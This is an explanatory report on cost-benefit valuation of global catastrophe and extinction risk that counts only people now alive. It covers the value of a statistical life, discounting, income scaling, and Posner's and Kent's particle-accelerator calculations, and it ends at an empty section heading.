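# Valuing the Reduction of Global Catastrophic Risk by the Lives of People Now Alive

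## What does it mean to value a catastrophe by the lives of people now alive?

Governments typically use cost-benefit analysis to judge whether a safety measure is worth its price. Analysts estimate how many deaths the measure would prevent, multiply that number by an official sum of money per death, and compare the result with the cost. Transport departments do this for crash barriers, and environmental agencies have done it for limits on soot. Over the past two decades, a few writers have applied the method to disasters far outside any agency's ordinary work, chiefly nuclear war, engineered pandemics and accidents with advanced AI, which could kill billions of people or everyone.

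Present-generation accounting values a catastrophe by counting only losses and gains to people now alive. It leaves out the people who would never be born if humanity died out, who are central to much of the philosophical writing about such disasters. Shulman and Thornley make the fullest case that this accounting still justifies a great deal of spending on prevention, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter for the collection *Essays on Longtermism*. They hold that governments should do much more against catastrophe "even if future generations do not matter at all". They set those generations aside partly because they doubt that voters would accept the burdens that longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's long-run future goes well, could argue for. They name Richard Posner's 2004 work as a precedent, and Seth Baum had argued in 2015 that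 more effort can be justified without appealing to the far future.

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and this report uses the same definition. Extinction means the death of every human being.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose that 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year from some hazard, say a contaminated water supply, and that each of them would pay up to $1,000 to be rid of it. Together they would pay $10 million. If nobody cleans the water, one of them will die on average, since 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1. So the group would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and that sum is the value of a statistical life (VSL). The same number comes out of one person's choice:

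VSL = willingness to pay ÷ risk reduction = $1,000 ÷ 0.0001 = $10 million.

The VSL is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. The life is called "statistical" because nobody in the example knows who would have died, so the figure is not the price of a named person. Someone who pays $1,000 to escape a 1-in-10,000 risk has not agreed to die for $10 million, and most people would refuse any sum for certain death. The VSL also doesn't measure what a person is worth morally or to their family.

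Small reductions in the risk of death have no direct market price, so economists have to infer one. American agencies mostly rely on wages, because employers have to pay extra to fill jobs with a higher risk of death. Suppose two jobs match in skill, hours and comfort, but one carries an additional yearly death risk of 1 in 10,000 and pays $1,000 more a year. Workers who take the riskier job are trading risk for money at $10 million per expected death. Real jobs never match this closely, so researchers compare large numbers of them statistically and try to hold everything except the risk constant. A wage premium measures willingness to accept, the least a person would take as compensation for bearing a risk, whereas the water example used willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to reduce one. Economists expect the two to be fairly close for very small risks.

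Purchases are another source, since people spend money on bike helmets, smoke alarms and airbags. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) treats safety as a significant factor in private decisions about both jobs and products. European agencies tend instead to use surveys in which researchers describe a small risk and ask people what they would pay to lower it.

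All of these methods have weaknesses. Workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are, and those who choose dangerous jobs may mind danger less than most people. Survey respondents don't spend real money, and many struggle to tell a risk of 1 in 10,000 from a risk of 1 in 100,000. The official ranges are correspondingly wide. Shulman and Thornley report that the Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

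### The official figures, and what changed in 2025 and 2026

US agencies now use similar values for a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as since updated, sets the value at $13.7 million for a base year of 2024. The department has kept the method it adopted in 2013, so the rise from $9.1 million for 2012 is due entirely to inflation and growth in real incomes. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2025* (Kearsley 2025) gives a central estimate of $13.6 million in 2024 dollars for the health department. Shulman and Thornley update the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) central value to about $12.2 million for 2021. A January 2026 article in The Daily Beast, *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life*, puts the agency's figure at roughly $11.7 million.

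British officials use the term "value of preventing a fatality." The Department for Transport's figure for a road death has been around £2 million in recent years, well under a third of the American one. Lower incomes and a different estimation method probably account for much of the gap, which does not imply that British lives are worth less. The choice of country can therefore change the result of a catastrophe calculation several-fold, even if the assumptions about the catastrophe stay the same.

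In January 2026 the EPA stopped applying its figure to limits on fine particulate matter and ozone. The New York Times reported that the agency planned to calculate only the cost to industry when it set those limits (Joselow 2026, *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution*). The agency said its past valuations of avoided deaths and illnesses were too uncertain (Bloomberg Law 2026, *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health*). For one updated rule, it estimated the cost to industry at about $22.6 million a year but gave no dollar value for the health effects (Health Policy Watch, *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments*). Lee Zeldin, who heads the agency, replied that it would still consider lives saved (ABC News 2026). W. Kip Viscusi, a Vanderbilt law professor who helped develop the government's system for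 valuing health risks, called a zero value for expected lives saved "unprecedented" and said that the air rules in question account for a dominant share of the mortality benefits of recent EPA regulation (Carrier Management 2026).

The VSL itself did not change, but the EPA's reason still matters for catastrophes. Estimates of deaths from soot draw on decades of epidemiology, and no comparable data exist on how far an AI safeguard lowers the chance of extinction. An agency that finds the soot estimates too uncertain to convert into dollars would surely reject the catastrophe estimates as well. Viscusi's remark suggests the reply that an analyst who leaves out a benefit is in effect estimating it at zero, which is often less accurate than an honest guess.

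Two smaller changes concern the rules of the method. In April 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that valued a child's life at twice an adult's. It withdrew that guidance on 24 February 2026 and returned to a single value for all ages, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, a summary of the official notice. In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked the Biden administration's revision of Circular A-4, the handbook on cost-benefit analysis for American regulators. Viscusi (2025), in *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, says that the revision had made it easier for proposed regulations to pass a cost-benefit test, and that the 2003 version had served administrations of both parties for about two decades.

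### Lives or years of life

The VSL gives every prevented death the same value, whether the person is 8 or 88. Health services more often value years of life, using either a value per statistical life-year or a value per quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which is a year of life weighted by the person's health. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions and Health Improvements* (2026), accepted by *Risk Analysis* in March, proposes gains in life expectancy as a common unit, so that departments of the same government would value the same gain equally.

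For air pollution, which mostly shortens the lives of older people, the choice between counting lives and counting life-years can decide the outcome of an analysis. A global catastrophe would kill people of every age, so the choice makes less difference, but it still matters. Shulman and Thornley estimate that preventing a catastrophe in 2033 would save about 14.6 billion American life-years, or some 44 years for each of 330 million people. At $100,000 per QALY, that is about $4.4 million per life, under two thirds of even the lowest VSL in the Department of Transportation's range. American analysts often cite a threshold of $50,000, which would halve that figure. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence long used a range of £20,000 to £30,000, and the British government announced in December 2025 that it would rise to £25,000 to £35,000 from April 2026. Shulman and Thornley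 object that the $50,000 threshold has no principled basis, that nobody has updated it since the mid-1990s, and that correcting it for inflation and growth alone would take it past $100,000. They seem right about the American number, but officials who reject cancer drugs costing more than £35,000 per year of life will still want a reason to apply a higher rate to a speculative safeguard.

### Expected deaths and reductions in risk

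Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. A 1-in-1,000 chance of an event that kills 5 billion people amounts to 5 million expected deaths. This figure is an average over the possible outcomes, not a forecast that 5 million people will die. The event will almost certainly not happen, but if it does, it will kill billions.

In this accounting, the value of a measure depends on how much it lowers the probability of a catastrophe in absolute terms. An analyst who knows only that a measure halves the risk knows very little about its value. Halving a risk of 10% removes 5 percentage points, while halving a risk of 2 in a million removes one chance in a million, a reduction that is 50,000 times smaller and worth proportionally less.

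A small absolute reduction in the risk of something that has never happened is hard to picture. Shulman and Thornley suggest imagining an enormous set of worlds like ours that differ in everything we are unsure about, with each possibility appearing as often as the evidence warrants. A package of measures that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points would prevent a catastrophe in one of every 1,000 such worlds, which they call a low bar.

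Whether cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is a low bar depends on the baseline risk. Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% risk over the century, or about 1.85% per decade if spread evenly. A cut of 0.1 points would remove about one twentieth of that decade's risk. If the true risk were a tenth as large, the same cut would remove more than half of it, and few people would call that a low bar. The baseline is contested. Shulman and Thornley concede that they have no long-run frequencies to go on and rely mainly on published judgments, and they describe the AI estimates as the most speculative of the three.

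### Discounting

A safeguard has to be paid for now, but the deaths it prevents would mostly occur years later, so analysts discount the benefit. They divide a benefit that arrives in *t* years by (1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>, where *r* is a yearly rate. The usual reasons are that money spent today could have earned a return elsewhere and that people prefer good things sooner. With a VSL of $10 million, preventing a death ten years from now is worth $7.4 million at a rate of 3% and $5.1 million at 7%. According to Shulman and Thornley, the White House's regulatory office has told agencies to use these two rates. They use 7% for their most cautious estimate.

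People pay more for safety as they become richer, so an analyst valuing a life saved in ten years' time should discount the VSL of that time, which will be higher than today's even after inflation. The higher VSL partly offsets the discounting, which would otherwise make that life count for half a life saved today, a result that may seem odd.

Britain has just revised its discount rate. The Treasury's old rate of 3.5% consisted of 0.5% for impatience, 2% for expected growth in consumption, and 1% for "catastrophic risk". The last component is odd when valuing the prevention of catastrophes, because it reduced the value of every future benefit partly on the grounds that a catastrophe might prevent anyone from enjoying it. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom 2026), an independent report to the Treasury, points out that the 1% combined existential risk, ordinary mortality and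 obsolescence without specifying how much each contributed. It recommends a standard rate of 3%, made up of a 2% risk-free rate and a 1% premium for the risk of the project itself. The Treasury said on 4 September 2026 that it would adopt 3% (Parashuraman, Reuters), and *greenbook* (Coverdale 2026), the manual to a software package for British appraisals, dates the revised schedule to October.

Freeman and Groom recommend a discount rate of only 1.5% for projects that insure society against severe disasters. Their examples include pandemic preparedness and defences against the largest terrorist attacks. At that rate, preventing a death in ten years, valued at $10 million, counts for $8.6 million today. They reason that such projects deliver their benefits when society is poor and every pound does more good. This reasoning fits a vaccine stockpile very well, but it is a weaker fit for a safeguard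 that stops an extinction from starting, because the people it saves go on living in a society of ordinary wealth. Even so, over a decade or two the choice of rate changes the answer by a factor of two or three at most, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the risk itself.

### The argument in four steps

With these pieces in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. For small changes in risk, preventing one expected death among people now alive is worth *V*, the value of a statistical life.
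2. A catastrophe of the kind in question would kill at least *N* people now alive.
3. A given measure would lower the probability of that catastrophe by Δ*p* over a stated period.
4. Therefore the measure would prevent at least Δ*p* × *N* expected deaths, and it is worth paying up to Δ*p* × *N* × *V* for it, less whatever discounting takes off.

The conclusion sets an upper limit on spending. A cheaper measure that reduces the risk by the same amount is still preferable. Some safety law exceeds this limit by applying a disproportion factor, which requires operators to spend a multiple of the benefit.

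The first premise looks harmless when applied to one person. Shulman and Thornley assume a world population below 9 billion, so in a global catastrophe each person's chance of dying is at least 5 in 9. A measure that cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points then cuts each person's own risk of death by about 5.5 in 10,000. That is a few times larger than the 1-in-10,000 risks that economists usually study, but similar in kind. At $7 million, their lowest VSL, this reduction is worth a little under $3,900 to an American, before discounting. The trade is ordinary for one person, but everybody faces it at once, and the wage studies and surveys behind *V* were never designed to cover that.

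The second premise is nearly true by definition once the kind of catastrophe is specified, but it requires care about who counts as now alive. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis also counts people who will be born before the disaster strikes. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to people alive in 2025, so counting only those people lowers the total by roughly a fifth. The conclusion depends most on the third premise, the one nobody has measurements for.

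The argument does not count the future generations that extinction would prevent. It counts languages, art, science and other species only to the extent that living people would pay to protect them. Its proponents can still value all of these things. Shulman and Thornley, for example, want governments to fund refuges for the sake of the long-run future if citizens are willing to pay for them. They leave such goods out of the main calculation so that the result holds even for readers who don't care about them.

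This is one reason they call their figures conservative. They also start from the bottom of the official VSL range and assume all the costs come at once, while the benefit arrives only at the end of the decade. They ignore disasters that kill fewer than 5 billion people, which the same measures would often also prevent. And they don't place a higher value on preventing worse kinds of death, although death in a nuclear winter is plausibly worse than death in a road accident, and both the EPA in 2010 and the British Treasury in 2003 recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for deaths in accidents.

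All of these choices lower the total, but they cannot make up for a mistake about Δ*p*, because a safeguard that does not reduce the risk has no value at any VSL. Some omissions also raise the total. Shulman and Thornley observe, in arguing against more extreme policies, that very cautious regulation of technology could deprive living people of cures for diseases, and a sum that counts only the deaths a safeguard prevents leaves out that loss.

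## How much is it worth to lower the risk of extinction by one in a million?

About 8.3 billion people are alive in 2026. If each death is valued at $10 million, a round number somewhat below the official American values, extinction would cost $83 quadrillion. A measure that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million prevents 8,300 expected deaths, so it is worth paying up to $83 billion for it, or $10 for every person on Earth.

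After reading a collection of essays on global catastrophic risks, a contributor to Econlib (2008) did this calculation with 7 billion people and got $70 billion. On those numbers, a chapter of the book with a one-in-a-million chance of removing a one-in-a-million risk would be worth $70,000. The writer doubted that any danger in the book except nuclear war clearly threatened people more than air travel does.

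The value of other reductions scales in proportion to their size. The shares in the last column are based on world output of roughly $120 trillion a year at market exchange rates.

| Reduction in the probability of extinction | Expected deaths prevented | Value at $10 million a life | Share of one year's world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 8.3 | $83 million | 0.00007% |
| 1 in 100 million | 83 | $830 million | 0.0007% |
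| 1 in 10 million | 830 | $8.3 billion | 0.007% |
| 1 in a million | 8,300 | $83 billion | 0.07% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 83,000 | $830 billion | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 830,000 | $8.3 trillion | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 million | $83 trillion | 69% |
| 1 in 100 | 83 million | $830 trillion | 690% |

The full $83 quadrillion is almost 700 years of world output, more than anyone could pay, so it is useful only as a rate for pricing small reductions in risk. The reductions in the bottom two rows are already large enough to make that rate less reliable. For a global catastrophe that kills exactly 5 billion people, every value falls by about two fifths, and lowering the risk by one in a million is worth $50 billion.

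The value of a reduction also depends on the period it covers. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, gives the example of a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century, an average of 2,500 a year, and compares the annual cost of protection with that annual loss. Similarly, a system that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million every year is worth up to $83 billion a year, while one that lowers the risk for the whole century by one in a million is worth $83 billion once, less discounting.

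Asteroids are the easiest danger to test this on, because astronomers can estimate how often they strike. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the risk of human extinction*, bases the case for prevention mainly on future lives. But he also calculated, as quoted in RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020), that ordinary life valuations would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if humanity were going to die out within a generation anyway. At $10 million a life, that is equivalent to preventing 1,600 to 3,200 expected deaths a year. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, puts the expected toll of all asteroid impacts at 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, so Matheny's range is plausible for a defence that prevented a good part of them. Actual spending at the time was about $4 million a year.

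### Values scaled to income

An American on $90,000 a year earns $10 in under fifteen minutes of work. Someone who lives on $2,000 a year needs nearly two days. There is little reason to expect them to pay the same amount to remove a one-in-a-million chance of death, and economists who value lives across countries usually scale the American figure down:

V<sub>c</sub> = V<sub>US</sub> × (y<sub>c</sub> ÷ y<sub>US</sub>)<sup>η</sup>

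Here V<sub>c</sub> is the VSL in country *c*, *y* is income per head, and η is the income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. The VSL in poor countries depends heavily on η. With an American VSL of $10 million and an American income of $90,000, the person on $2,000 has a VSL of $1.5 million if η is 0.5, $222,000 if it is 1, and $33,000 if it is 1.5.

*Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) starts from an American value of $9.6 million and applies an income elasticity of 1 to the rest of the world. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) suggests that analysts try 160 times income per head, 100 times income per head, and an American value scaled with an elasticity of 1.5.

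An elasticity of 1 has a consequence that is easy to miss. The formula shrinks to V<sub>c</sub> = k × y<sub>c</sub>, where k = V<sub>US</sub> ÷ y<sub>US</sub>, or about 111 on the numbers above. If country *c* has N<sub>c</sub> people, the cost of losing everyone is

Σ N<sub>c</sub> × k × y<sub>c</sub> = k × Σ N<sub>c</sub> × y<sub>c</sub> = k × world income.

The total is k times world income, regardless of how many people there are or how unequally income is distributed. With k at 111 and world income at $120 trillion, extinction costs $13.3 quadrillion, about a sixth of the uniform figure, and the average VSL is $1.6 million.

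| Reduction in the probability of extinction | Value at 111 times income ($10 million in the US) | Share of one year's world output | Value at 160 times income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | $13 million | 0.00001% | $19 million |
| 1 in 100 million | $133 million | 0.0001% | $192 million |
| 1 in 10 million | $1.3 billion | 0.001% | $1.9 billion |
| 1 in a million | $13 billion | 0.01% | $19 billion |
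| 1 in 100,000 | $133 billion | 0.1% | $192 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1.3 trillion | 1.1% | $1.9 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $13 trillion | 11% | $19 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | $133 trillion | 111% | $192 trillion |

If each life is valued at 100 times annual income, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth $12 billion. That figure uses market exchange rates. Adjusting for lower prices in poor countries raises world income to more than $200 trillion, and the value of the reduction to more than $20 billion.

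Because the total depends on income, some very large losses of life add little to it. A billion people who each live on $1,000 a year have a combined income of $1 trillion. They would make up 12% of the dead in an extinction but less than 1% of its estimated cost in dollars.

Many people find this repugnant because it seems to put a lower price on poor people's lives. Defenders of scaling answer that a VSL only measures what people would give up out of their own income. At an elasticity of 1, the person on $2,000 would pay about 22 cents to eliminate a one-in-a-million risk. A government that taxes him $10 for it leaves him worse off in his own view, because he would rather have spent the money on food or medicine. That argument seems right when the people protected also pay, but it is much less convincing when richer people pay, because his small budget then doesn't show how much his survival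 matters. Governments also ignore income differences at home. American agencies, for example, apply the same value to rich and poor Americans.

The two positions are arithmetically closer than they look. Welfare economists commonly assume that an extra dollar does good in inverse proportion to the recipient's income. Under that assumption, an analyst can weight each person's VSL by ȳ ÷ y, where y is the person's income and ȳ is the average world income, about $14,500. Each person's VSL is 111 × y, so the weighted figure is 111 × ȳ, or $1.6 million, for everybody. All lives now count equally, and the total is still $13.3 quadrillion. Using American income in place of ȳ gives the uniform $10 million. Treating people equally therefore requires the same figure for everyone, but not necessarily the American one.

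Scaling the value of a life by income is also less objectionable for extinction than for other risks. If a government has too little vaccine for everyone, income-scaled values favour giving it to rich patients. A safeguard against extinction protects everyone, so scaling affects how much the world should spend on it but not whose life it saves. The objection still applies to a catastrophe that would spare some countries, since scaling could then favour protecting the richer ones.

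### Years of life

Counting the years of life lost gives a total between the two. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* makes a deliberately rough estimate from a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. Each person would lose 32.5 years on average, for a total of 247 billion life-years in a population of 7.6 billion. With 8.3 billion people, the loss is about 270 billion life-years.

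Those numbers are probably too low, because life expectancy at birth includes people who die young, and someone who has already reached 38 can expect to live past 70.5. By those numbers, lowering the risk by one in a million saves an expected 270,000 life-years. At $129,000 per life-year, a value from research on kidney dialysis, that is worth about $35 billion, or $4.2 million per life. At $50,000 per life-year it is worth $13.5 billion, which is almost exactly the income-scaled figure, but only by coincidence. Poorer countries tend to have younger populations, so valuing every life-year equally gives their residents a larger share of the total than valuing every life equally.

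### Posner's $600 trillion

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). That is less than a hundredth of $83 quadrillion, even though it makes some allowance for future generations. Johnson (2009) explains the calculation in *The Black Hole Case*, a law article about attempts to stop the Large Hadron Collider. Posner valued each of 6 billion lives at $50,000, which gives $300 trillion, then doubled the result as a "crude adjustment" for the people who would never be born. Counting only the present generation, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would therefore be worth just $300 million.

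Posner knew that $50,000 was far below the usual value. The Harvard Crimson reports that he drew on a 2003 paper on the VSL by Viscusi and Joseph Aldy. According to Johnson, the wage evidence gave about $5 million, and Posner divided it by 100 because the probabilities were so small. Posner reasoned that willingness to pay is not proportional to risk. Someone who wants $5,000 to accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of death might refuse any sum to accept a 1-in-2 chance. If the amount people demand per unit of risk rises that steeply for large risks, it may also fall for tiny ones, and people might demand nothing to bear a risk of one in many millions.

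Johnson rejects the cut because a death is equally bad however unlikely it was beforehand. He imagines a peach with a one-in-a-billion chance of carrying lethal bacteria. The peach either carries them or it doesn't, and the odds only express our ignorance. If it kills someone, that death is as bad as if the odds had been one in three. If people pay too little attention to small risks, he thinks cost-benefit analysis should correct that mistake. He restores the $5 million per life, multiplies it by 6 billion people, and gets $30 quadrillion.

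His argument is not quite sufficient, because the rate at which people trade money for risk could fall at low probabilities even if every death is equally bad. But it can be completed. Suppose 6 billion people each face a separate 1 in 100 million risk of death and ignore it because it is too small to bother with. On average, 60 of them will die. If a government adds up what each person would pay to avoid the risk, the total is zero, so it places no value on preventing those 60 deaths.

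Parson, a University of Michigan professor who reviewed Posner's book for the *Journal of Economic Literature*, finds none of Posner's reasons "remotely persuasive". Wage studies lack data on risks below one in a million, but at $5 million a life such a risk is worth $5 or less, which would hardly show up in wages. People often ignore small risks, but they overestimate those they find unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreadful, and extinction is surely all of these. The steep rise in the value of life at high risks follows from standard models of rational choice, but in those models the value is constant once the risk falls below roughly 1 in 1,000, so they don't support a further drop at very low risks.

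The hundredfold cut also leads to results that Posner can't have wanted. He considered an asteroid two kilometres wide that would kill 1.5 billion people. Its probability was above his threshold of one in a million, so he valued each life at $2 million and put the loss at $3 quadrillion. Parson's figures show that this made the death of a quarter of humanity five times as costly as the death of everyone. Whether a risk meets the threshold also depends on the period an analyst chooses. Posner assumed that a particle accelerator on Long Island had a 1-in-10-million chance each year of destroying the Earth, and that it would run for ten years. The annual risk is a tenth of the threshold, but the risk over the machine's lifetime is right at it.

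Parson calculates that conventional values would multiply Posner's total by 40 to 100, depending on how the analyst treats differences in wealth between countries. Without the doubling for future people, the total would be $12 quadrillion to $30 quadrillion. The upper end is Johnson's figure, and the lower end is close to the income-scaled total for 2026.

### What a collider calculation shows about the method

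Posner wanted his total for a practical decision, whether the accelerator should run at all. Some physicists had discussed the possibility that it might create "strangelets", lumps of exotic matter that could convert the whole planet into more of the same. Most experts thought this vanishingly unlikely. Johnson writes Posner's calculation as an equation:

net benefit = research benefit − cost of building and running − (probability × loss)

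The discounted values are $2.1 billion for research, $1.7 billion for costs and $500 trillion for extinction. With a one-in-a-million probability of extinction over ten years, the expected loss from extinction is $500 million and the net benefit is minus $100 million. Johnson then makes reasonable changes to two inputs. He raises the research benefit from $250 million a year to $350 million, since Posner admitted that his figure was arbitrary, and lowers the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000. The net benefit becomes $1.1 billion. If he had used his own $30 quadrillion for extinction, the expected loss would have been about $25 billion after the same discounting, far more than the accelerator's benefits could justify.

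The probability affects the result even more than the value placed on a life. Parson reruns the calculation with upper limits on the risk from different scientific assessments. The expected loss is $500 million with Posner's probability, $10 million with a limit from CERN, and $10,000 with the lowest limit in an American assessment. These results differ by a factor of up to 50,000, while the disputed values of a life differ by a factor of about 100.

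Johnson concludes that cost-benefit analysis is little help in cases like this. He even wonders whether a quick extinction would count as a loss, since American common law awards no damages for death itself and nobody would be left to grieve. But a gap in tort law doesn't show that death is no loss, since people pay to avoid dying whether or not anyone will mourn them. His worry about the inputs to the analysis is better founded.

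A finite value at least avoids a worse problem, which Johnson also demonstrates. Physicists had reported that the Large Hadron Collider posed "no risk of any significance whatsoever" of creating a dangerous black hole. If the loss of the Earth is assigned an infinite cost, the expected cost of the risk is zero if this phrase means a probability of zero, but infinite if it means one in a trillion, in which case no benefit could justify the experiment. If the loss is valued at $83 quadrillion, a one-in-a-trillion risk has an expected cost of $83,000.

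Posner also ran the calculation backwards, dividing what the government spent each year against a danger by the loss that danger would cause. He treated the result as the yearly probability at which the spending would be about right. Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005) records his talk on the book in Washington on 2 March 2005, and Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* reports the numbers. A biological attack that killed 100 million Americans would cost $700 trillion at $7 million per life, plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The government was spending $2 billion a year on prevention, which implies a probability of 1 in 500,000. Posner thought the true probability was much higher and concluded that the government was spending too little.

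The reporter objected that Posner had left out intelligence, military operations and medical research, and guessed that a full count would imply a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. For a loss of $1 quadrillion, that range requires relevant spending of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. A total of $100 billion is conceivable if most counter-terrorism spending counts, but $1 trillion is not.

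Parson's deeper objection is that Posner compares spending with the whole risk rather than with the part that more spending would remove. Suppose that spending *E* leaves a probability P = k × E<sup>−a</sup>, where *k* is now a constant and *a* measures how effectively spending reduces the risk. The sum of spending and expected loss, E + P × L, is smallest when E = a × P × L, so Posner's test is exact only if *a* equals 1. If no available measure lowers the risk, *a* is zero and the right amount to spend is nothing, however large the loss. The four-step argument avoids this mistake because it multiplies the loss by Δ*p*, the part of the risk that a measure removes.

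### Why the published totals differ

Most of the spread in the estimates comes from the value per life and from whether the writer counts future people. Population growth since 2004 accounts for less than a factor of 1.4.

| Estimate | Value per life | Lives counted | Cost of extinction | Value of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posner's 2004 book | $50,000 | 6 billion, doubled for future people | $600 trillion | $600 million |
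| Scaled to income, 2026 | $1.6 million on average | 8.3 billion | $13.3 quadrillion | $13 billion |
| Johnson | $5 million | 6 billion | $30 quadrillion | $30 billion |
| Life-years, 2026 | $4.2 million ($129,000 a year) | 8.3 billion | $35 quadrillion | $35 billion |
| Econlib | $10 million | 7 billion | $70 quadrillion | $70 billion |
| Uniform American value, 2026 | $10 million | 8.3 billion | $83 quadrillion | $83 billion |
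| Walsh, in RealClearScience | $50,000 | about 3 quadrillion, present and future | $150 quintillion | $150 trillion |

Johnson also tries a version with future people, in which 6 billion people live on Earth for the next 5 billion years and each year of a person's life is valued at $129,000. Including future generations affects the result far more than any other choice in the calculation. The total is $3.87 septillion, about 150 million times what the same formula gives for the remaining years of people now alive.

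Some published figures are harder to interpret. An article that Afflictor reposted credits Posner with a total of $336 quadrillion based on the Earth's future population, but Johnson and Parson both take a figure of $600 trillion from his book. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* values a 1% reduction in catastrophic AI risk by 2050 at $8.4 billion, using $7 million a life and a 3% discount rate. The 1% is presumably a hundredth of the forecast risk rather than a full percentage point, since a full point off the risk of a disaster that killed one American in ten would be worth about $2.3 trillion before discounting.

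Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian politician, describes the multiplication in words but gives no total. In *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the text of a lecture at the University of Tasmania on 21 May 2026, he combines the VSL with the world's population and "even a modest probability of catastrophe", and concludes that the implied willingness to pay is very large. For numbers he turns to the economist Charles Jones, who works in shares of national income, which are easier to present to an audience. Leigh also cites Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century. Multiplying that probability by $83 quadrillion gives about $14 quadrillion, or 115 years of world output.

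Leigh's formal framework is broader than present-generation accounting. He writes social welfare as

W = E ∫ e<sup>−ρt</sup> u(c<sub>t</sub>) S<sub>t</sub> dt

where u(c<sub>t</sub>) is the wellbeing that people get from consumption at time *t*, ρ is a discount rate, and S<sub>t</sub> is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. Extinction switches off everything that would have followed, including the lives of people not yet born. Leigh thinks those lives matter, but he holds that standard methods support large spending even at zero weight for them. He accepts that nobody can specify the probabilities as an insurer would. He still prefers an uncertain calculation to none, because without one economists would have no disciplined way to think about the size of the loss.

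### Expected deaths without money

An analyst can also ask how many expected deaths a society would tolerate, without converting them to money. The physicist Adrian Kent did this for the same accelerator in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). One group of physicists had put the chance of disaster over ten years below 2 in 100 million and called this limit safe and stringent. With 6 billion people alive, that limit allows up to 120 expected deaths. A second group's most cautious limit, 1 in 100,000, allows up to 60,000.

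Kent then asks whether the authorities would have approved an accelerator that was certain to kill 120 members of the public, say through radiation. He thinks they plainly would not, and guesses that most people would set the limit below about ten deaths. If a society is averse to risk and regards the loss of *N* lives as at least *N* times as bad as the loss of one, then a 2-in-100-million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. Both assumptions are standard in risk analysis, and the leader of CERN's panel, who called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population, would need to reject one of them.

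Kent stresses that these figures are limits, not estimates. The true risk may well have been zero. He considers only whether the limits were reassuring without the theoretical arguments against strangelets.

Kent takes a stricter standard from British rules on nuclear waste. Regulators required the yearly risk of serious harm to the most exposed people to stay below 1 in 100,000, and they expected operators to keep reducing it until it fell below one in a million. Kent takes this to forbid a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. That allows five millionths of an expected death a year, and dividing by 6 billion people gives a limit on extinction risk of about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year. When he adds 10<sup>17</sup> future lives, the limit falls to 1 in 10<sup>22</sup>.

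The first limit is far stricter than any monetary calculation would support. If extinction is valued at $83 quadrillion, a yearly risk of 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> is valued at $83, which is too little for any finance ministry to delay an experiment. Part of the gap comes from Kent's choice of five people. He notes that the most exposed group can number a few hundred, and if 300 people each faced a one-in-a-million risk, the same reasoning would give a limit sixty times looser. Most of the gap arises because a safety limit like this ignores benefits. Kent calls that criticism partially fair. He accepts that research might lead to discoveries that save many lives, and that his limit may therefore be too strict, but he answers that this argument could only show that the risk is worth taking, not that it is negligible.

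Kent also discusses the popular shortcut of accepting an artificial extinction risk if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, around 1 in a billion a year. He is unpersuaded, because an industry that killed 10,000 unconsenting people a year could not justify those deaths by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes. Removing a yearly risk of 1 in a billion is worth $83 million a year at the uniform American value and $13 million at income-scaled values. The people running an experiment that passes the asteroid test could still owe the public that much safety spending every year, if the money would remove the risk.

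## What happens when the total exceeds what people can pay?

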